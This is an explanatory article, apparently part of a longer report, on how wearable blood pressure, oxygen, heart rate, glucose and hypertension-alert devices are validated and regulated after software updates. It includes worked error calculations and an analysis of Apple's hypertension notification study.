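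US rules require a company to make a new submission before it changes a cleared device in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The company first decides whether a change meets that threshold, and must document its decision. Fixing a typo in the app wouldn't meet it, but retraining the model usually would, since a monitor's effectiveness is mostly its accuracy.

A new submission for every retraining would be slow, so Congress in 2022 let the FDA approve changes in advance. The company includes a predetermined change control plan in its original submission. Under FDA guidance finalised in December 2024, the plan has three parts. For a blood pressure wristband they might look like this:

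| Part of the plan | Possible content |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Retrain the network on more recordings from the same sensor, with the same inputs and for the same users |
| Modification protocol | Which data the company will use, how it will retrain, which tests the new version must pass, and how it will release or withdraw the update |
| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks, such as a lower average error alongside a higher one in older people |

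If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can release updates that follow it without another submission. Changes outside the plan, such as a new claim for use in pregnancy, go through the normal process. A separate draft guidance from January 2025 on AI-enabled devices recommends that companies describe their training and test data, report results for subgroups and explain how they will monitor performance after sale.

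### What evidence should an update need?

Repeating the full study for every update would be expensive, and often unnecessary. If the company kept the raw signals and reference readings from the original study, it can run the new software on them. It can also compare the two versions directly, without any reference. The new version's error is the old version's error plus the difference between the two outputs, so its SD has an upper limit:

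$$SD_{new} \le SD_{old} + SD_{difference}$$

Suppose the validated version's errors had an SD of 6.5 mmHg. If the differences between the new and old outputs have an SD of 1, the new error SD can be at most 7.5, which is within ISO's limit of 8. If the differences have an SD of 3, the new error SD could be anywhere from 3.5 to 9.5, and the company would need reference readings to determine it. The company also has to check the new mean error, which it can calculate by adding the average difference to the old mean error.

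This comparison needs no cuff, so a company could run it on signals from thousands of users. It also detects smaller shifts than separate validation studies can. If the differences between the outputs have an SD of 3 mmHg, a comparison on 85 people measures the average shift to within about 0.6 mmHg. Two separate validation studies, each with 85 people and an SD of 7 mmHg, would measure it to within about 2.1 mmHg.

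Each software update must always be compared with the version tested in the original study. If each update's readings may differ from the previous version's by an SD of 1 mmHg, three updates could raise the SD of a device's error from 6.5 to 9.5 mmHg, even though each change looked small.

Replaying old signals can test a new model, but not firmware that changes the lamp's brightness, the sampling rate or when the device records, because the old signals were recorded without those changes. A company needs new volunteers to test such firmware. It also needs them if it has tried many candidate versions on the same 85 people and kept the best.

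The choice of test matters as much for updates as for the first release. Of the devices compared earlier, the one trained on medium pressure changes was less accurate at rest than the one trained on small changes, but more accurate when pressure changed by large amounts. If a company updated the small-change device to work like the medium-change one, the update would fail under a plan that checked only resting accuracy. Worse, the reverse update would pass, even though it would make the device less accurate during large changes.

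None of this applies to wellness products. The closeout letter covers only the modified version of Blood Pressure Insights. The FDA gave WHOOP a contact for questions about future changes but set no test for them. WHOOP could retrain its model without a submission, and users would have no way to know that an earlier comparison with clinical readings no longer applied.

Makers can ask lists of validated monitors, such as STRIDE BP and the one run for the American Medical Association, to accept a new model based on an older model's validation study if the parts that determine the reading, chiefly the cuff and the algorithm, are the same. This works well for cuff monitors, whose makers often change only the case or the display, but less well for wearables, because an update can change the algorithm while the model name stays the same. For wearables, a list would have to name the software version,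 and the app would have to show it beside each reading.

European law is broadly similar. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, the maker's stated purpose decides whether a product is a medical device, and software for lifestyle and well-being is outside the rules. A blood pressure monitor for medical use normally needs approval from an independent body before it can carry the CE mark that allows its sale, and the maker must report substantial changes to that body. Under the EU's AI Act, changes planned in advance don't require a new assessment if the maker documented them at the first one. But neither law requires cuffless devices to pass a specific protocol, and the Aktiia bracelet already carried a CE mark when Tan and colleagues tested it.

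## Can the same method check oxygen saturation, heart rate, glucose and hypertension alerts?

For oxygen saturation and heart rate it can, and investigators could check glucose in much the same way if a credible optical device existed. Hypertension alerts need different arithmetic, because an alert puts the wearer in a category and gives no number. Each claim offers something different for the main parts of a blood pressure protocol:

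| | Oxygen saturation | Heart rate | Glucose | Hypertension alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | Arterial blood | Electrocardiogram | Blood sample | A month of home cuff readings |
| Way to make the true value vary | Air diluted with nitrogen | Exercise | Food or an infusion | None within a month |
| Limit set beforehand | Yes | Voluntary for most consumer devices | Yes, for finger-prick meters | None published in Apple's study |
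| Baseline predictor | Always 97% | Usual rate for the wearer's pace | Usual curve for the time and last meal | Age |

### Oxygen saturation

Makers of medical oximeters follow ISO 80601-2-61. Its second edition, ISO's *Medical electrical equipment* (2017), requires at least ten healthy adults and 200 paired readings, and investigators deliberately lower each volunteer's oxygen. Open Critical Care's *Oxygen FAQ* describes a session in which the volunteer lies propped up with a nose clip on and breathes through a mouthpiece. An operator adds nitrogen to the air until the volunteer's oxygen saturation settles at a chosen level, and repeats this in ten to twelve steps between 100% and 70%. At each level the team waits for 30 to 60 seconds of stability, then draws two blood samples half a minute apart from a thin tube in an artery at the wrist. A laboratory instrument measures how much of the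 haemoglobin carries oxygen.

The 2017 edition allows a pooled root mean square error (Arms) of up to 4 percentage points, and the FDA's 2013 guidance allows up to 3. An oximeter with no mean error and an Arms of 4 would read at least 8 points too high about 2% of the time, so a patient at 86% would occasionally see 94% or more.

The test is strong because it forces oxygen saturation across a wide range. An oximeter with no sensor that always showed 97% would be within a point or two of the truth for nearly every healthy person at sea level. But in a session with true levels of 70, 73, 76, 80, 83, 86, 89, 92, 95, 98 and 100%, its Arms would be 15, and always showing the average of those levels would still give 9.7. Each volunteer passes through the whole range, so a device can't pass by guessing from who is wearing it, as a calibrated wristband can in the cuff test.

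The small sample is a weakness. *Pulse oximeter performance and skin pigment* (2025) tested 34 oximeters in sessions like this with at least 24 people each. Of these, 28 met ISO's limit of 4 and 22 met the FDA's limit of 3. In simulations, 18 of the 34 could pass or fail depending on which volunteers were chosen. Only one met the criteria that the team expected in the FDA's next rules, which add limits on differences between skin tones, although more passed when the groups were larger.

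ISO and the FDA are both making their oximeter rules stricter. The third edition of ISO's *Medical electrical equipment* (2026) came out in April. Its final draft lists a lower maximum Arms, more participants and a required check on how errors vary with skin pigmentation. The FDA's draft guidance recommends at least 3,000 paired readings, with 20 or more from each person. It also recommends that the whole confidence interval for Arms be below 3, so an oximeter with an estimated Arms of 2.9 would usually fail.

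The volunteers are still healthy, and investigators may warm their hands to improve circulation. Many patients who need an oximeter have cold hands and a weak pulse, and people move around while wearing a watch. The FDA draft partly deals with this by recommending motion tests for oximeters that monitor continuously, and a warning on the display when a reading is more than 30 seconds old. But the draft doesn't apply to oximeters sold for wellness, which include many of those sold in pharmacies and online, according to MedTech Dive.

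### Heart rate

Heart rate is one of the easiest optical sensor readings to check. An electrocardiogram registers every beat, so its count is practically exact, and a few minutes on a treadmill can raise a volunteer's heart rate from 65 to 160 beats a minute. However, many consumer devices have no binding limit on heart rate error, because companies can sell the reading as wellness information.

For medical oximeters, which also show pulse rate, the FDA draft recommends bench tests with an electronic simulator, including one with a very weak pulse and others with motion. A simulator is useful for testing pulse rate because the software only has to count pulses. The oxygen reading depends on a formula that each maker derives from data from volunteers, and Open Critical Care warns that no simulator can reliably predict an oximeter's accuracy on people.

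The US Consumer Technology Association publishes a voluntary protocol for fitness wearables, CTA-2065, and INTERLIVE, a network of European universities working with Huawei, issued recommendations in 2021. Researchers often accept an average error of up to 10% of the true heart rate, which is loose enough for a device with fake readings to pass.

Suppose a watch has a motion sensor but no optical one. It shows 70 beats a minute when the wearer is still, 100 for walking and 150 for running. People's real rates scatter around those averages with SDs of 10, 12 and 12:

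| Activity | Average error (beats a minute) | Share of true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Still | 8 | 12% |
| Walking | 10 | 10% |
| Running | 10 | 6% |

The average error over the three activities is about 9%, so the fake would count as accurate. A tighter limit would catch it, and one is feasible for heart rate because the electrocardiogram adds almost no error. Investigators could also choose activities in which heart rate does not follow pace. On an exercise bike with the wrist resting on the handlebar, for example, the fake would show 70 while the rider's heart was beating at 140.

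### Glucose

A laboratory can measure glucose accurately in a small blood sample. ISO 15197, the standard for finger-prick meters, requires at least 95% of a meter's readings to fall within 15 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) of the laboratory value when that value is below 100 mg/dL, and within 15% of it at higher levels.

An optical glucose monitor worth testing is harder to find. FDA's safety notice *Do Not Use Smartwatches or Smart Rings to Measure Blood Glucose Levels* (2024) stated that the agency had not authorised any watch or ring that measures glucose on its own, although dozens of companies were making them. A wrong reading can lead someone with diabetes to take too much insulin, which can cause a coma or death within hours.

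Little had changed by August 2026. *Samsung Galaxy Watch Blood Sugar Tracking* (Gonzales, 2026) reported in June that glucose tracking on Samsung's watch was still only a rumour. The wearable that the FDA (2026) authorised in August, the Libre Duo, is a continuous glucose and ketone monitor, a type of device with a sensor that pierces the skin.

An optical glucose watch could nevertheless look accurate in a careless study, because glucose follows meals and the clock. Suppose a watch with no sensor shows the usual curve for a person who eats at regular times. These are invented readings, in mg/dL, from someone without diabetes:

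| Time | Laboratory value | Fake watch | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before breakfast | 88 | 92 | +4 |
| An hour after breakfast | 134 | 128 | −6 |
| Before lunch | 91 | 93 | +2 |
| An hour after lunch | 122 | 130 | +8 |
| Mid-afternoon | 95 | 94 | −1 |
| An hour after dinner | 138 | 130 | −8 |

The mean error is close to zero, the correlation is 0.97, and every reading is well within the limit for meters. But if a person with diabetes took insulin and then missed lunch, their glucose might be 55 an hour later, and the watch would show 130.

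A subtler version of the same fault could occur even with a working optical sensor. Heart rate and blood flow change after a meal, so a model could learn to detect that the wearer has eaten and add the typical rise in glucose. Investigators could test for this by giving each volunteer two lunches of similar size on different days, one high in sugar and one with almost none, and entering neither in the app. A model that relies on detecting meals would show a similar rise after both.

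ISO 15197 also sets quotas for low and high glucose, much like the pressure quotas for cuffs. A meter tests a drop of blood, so laboratories can fill the extreme ranges by adjusting the glucose in some samples. A watch takes its reading from the body, so investigators would have to change the volunteer's own glucose with food or a supervised infusion, and they could not safely lower it to the levels that matter most.

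### Hypertension alerts

The FDA cleared Apple's hypertension notifications in September 2025. The feature never shows a blood pressure value. The watch records a minute of PPG about every two hours while the wearer sits still. A deep network, trained by Apple on recordings without blood pressure data, turns each recording into features. Simpler models trained on home cuff readings convert the features into risk scores. After 30 days the software averages the scores, leaving out those from sleep, and sends an alert if the average is above a threshold.

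Apple (2025) fixed the algorithm before its main validation study, which enrolled 2,229 adults with no diagnosis of hypertension. They wore the watch for 30 days and measured their blood pressure at home twice a day with an Omron arm cuff. The analysis covers the 1,863 who supplied enough data and followed the protocol:

| Average by the home cuff (mmHg) | People | Alerted | Share alerted |
|---|---|---|---|
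| Normal: below 120 and below 80 | 970 | 46 | 4.7% |
| Elevated: 120–129 and below 80 | 308 | 53 | 17.2% |
| Stage 1 hypertension: 130–134 or 80–84 | 304 | 90 | 29.6% |
| Stage 2 hypertension: 135 or more, or 85 or more | 281 | 151 | 53.7% |

Mean error and SD don't apply to an alert, so it is judged by sensitivity and specificity instead. Sensitivity is the share of people with hypertension who get an alert, here 241 of 585, or 41.2%. Specificity is the share of people without hypertension who get no alert, here 1,179 of 1,278, or 92.3%. An 85-person study would be far too small to measure these. With the same mix of people, it would include about 26 with hypertension, and the sensitivity estimate would have a margin of error of about 19 percentage points either way.

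Neither figure gives the chance that a person who gets an alert has hypertension. That is the positive predictive value, and it depends on *p*, the share of wearers who have hypertension without knowing it:

$$\text{predictive value} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times p}{\text{sensitivity} \times p + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1-p)}$$

A *JAMA* analysis took *p* from a national survey of US adults. As University of Utah's *New Study Reveals Gaps in Smartwatch’s Ability* (2026) reports, it was 14% among people under 30 and 45% among those aged 60 and over. In 1,000 wearers, Apple's figures then give:

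| | 14% have hypertension | 45% have hypertension |
|---|---|---|
| Hypertension, alerted | 58 | 185 |
| Hypertension, not alerted | 82 | 265 |
| No hypertension, alerted | 66 | 42 |
| No hypertension, not alerted | 794 | 508 |
| Chance of hypertension after an alert | 47% | 81% |
| Chance of hypertension with no alert | 9% | 34% |

An alert is worth following up with a cuff at either rate. The lack of one is only weak reassurance for an older person, whose chance of having hypertension falls only from 45% to 34%. The researchers feared that false reassurance would keep some people from a proper check, according to The Independent's *Warning issued over Apple Watch blood pressure alert*. Apple tells users during set-up that the feature misses some cases. Apple (2025) expected to notify over a million people with undiagnosed hypertension in the first year, which would benefit those who then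 use a cuff.

The result also depends on the threshold used to define hypertension. English guidelines set it at 135/85 for readings taken outside the clinic, so Apple's stage 1 group counts as not having hypertension. Sensitivity then rises to 53.7% and specificity falls to 88.1%. Castanon, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement error adjusted prevalence of undiagnosed hypertension in England*, estimated that about 11% of people in their forties with no diagnosis are above that threshold. Only about 36% of alerts in this undiagnosed group would be correct.

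Errors in blood pressure readings also affect this calculation. Castanon and colleagues put undiagnosed hypertension among people over 40 at 27.7% from readings at a single visit, and at 21.8% after adjusting for how such readings differ from a person's usual pressure. That adjustment alone lowers the predictive value from 63% to 56%. Apple's study used a home cuff as its reference, whereas English guidance has recommended ambulatory monitoring for diagnosis since 2011, as McDonagh, Cross and colleagues (2026) point out in *Waking up to wearables*. Averaging 60 home readings removes most random error, but a cuff that always reads 5 mmHg too low for one person can still put that person in the wrong category.

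Apple's paper doesn't compare the feature with a baseline predictor, but the English data allow a rough comparison. By Castanon and colleagues' figures for people over 40, an app that alerted everyone aged 70 or over and nobody else would reach about 34% of those with undiagnosed hypertension and 12.5% of those without. At the same threshold, Apple's feature reached 53.7% and 11.9%, so the optical signal probably adds information beyond age. But the two groups are different, and an app that also used sex and weight would do better than one that used age alone. Apple found that older and heavier people got more correct alerts and more false ones. The company suggests more advanced disease as a possible reason, but a model that partly detects age and weight would give the same pattern.

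People with Fitzpatrick skin types V and VI made up 15.1% of those enrolled but 12.2% of those analysed, so about a third of them were missing from the analysis, compared with about 14% of everyone else. The skin-type figures need confirming, because the same table implies that Apple analysed more women than it enrolled, which means at least one of its figures is wrong.

A month-long study also can't show how false alerts build up. The software makes a new decision every 30 days. If each decision were independent, a person without hypertension would have a 62% chance of at least one false alert in a year. The real figure is probably much lower, because a person's arteries produce similar scores each month.

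BIHS suggests that for devices that only indicate risk, a new independent study may add little to a critical reading of the maker's own data. Apple's case suggests that such a study could add more. The *JAMA* team had to rely on Apple's sensitivity and specificity figures and listed this as a limitation. An independent study with ambulatory cuffs could check those figures and show why so many people with dark skin were missing.

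### When does the method transfer?

Investigators need a reference that is clearly better than the estimator, a true value they can vary, and a specified baseline. If the reference were only as accurate as the device, the recorded SD would be about 1.4 times the device's own, and investigators couldn't tell which of the two caused the error. If the true value doesn't vary, an estimator that always gives the same reading can pass. Without a baseline, a good score may come from the time of day, the wearer's age or a motion sensor rather than the optical signal.

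Hypertension alerts meet the second condition only partly. Nobody can ethically hold a volunteer's pressure high for a month, so investigators must recruit people whose pressures already differ. Such a study can support a claim that the watch identifies people with hypertension, but not a claim that it detects whether treatment is working. Investigators could test the treatment claim by following people for several months after they start a blood pressure drug.

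Sleep stages are harder to check. The reference is a technician's reading of brain waves, and two technicians often disagree. Deep sleep comes mostly early in the night and dreaming sleep mostly late, so a baseline that uses only the time of night predicts the stage fairly well. A recovery or stress score fails the first condition if the company that sells it also defines it, because there is no outside value to compare it with. Investigators could still test whether the score predicts something measurable, such as the next day's running time, but that would validate it as a forecast, not as a measurement.
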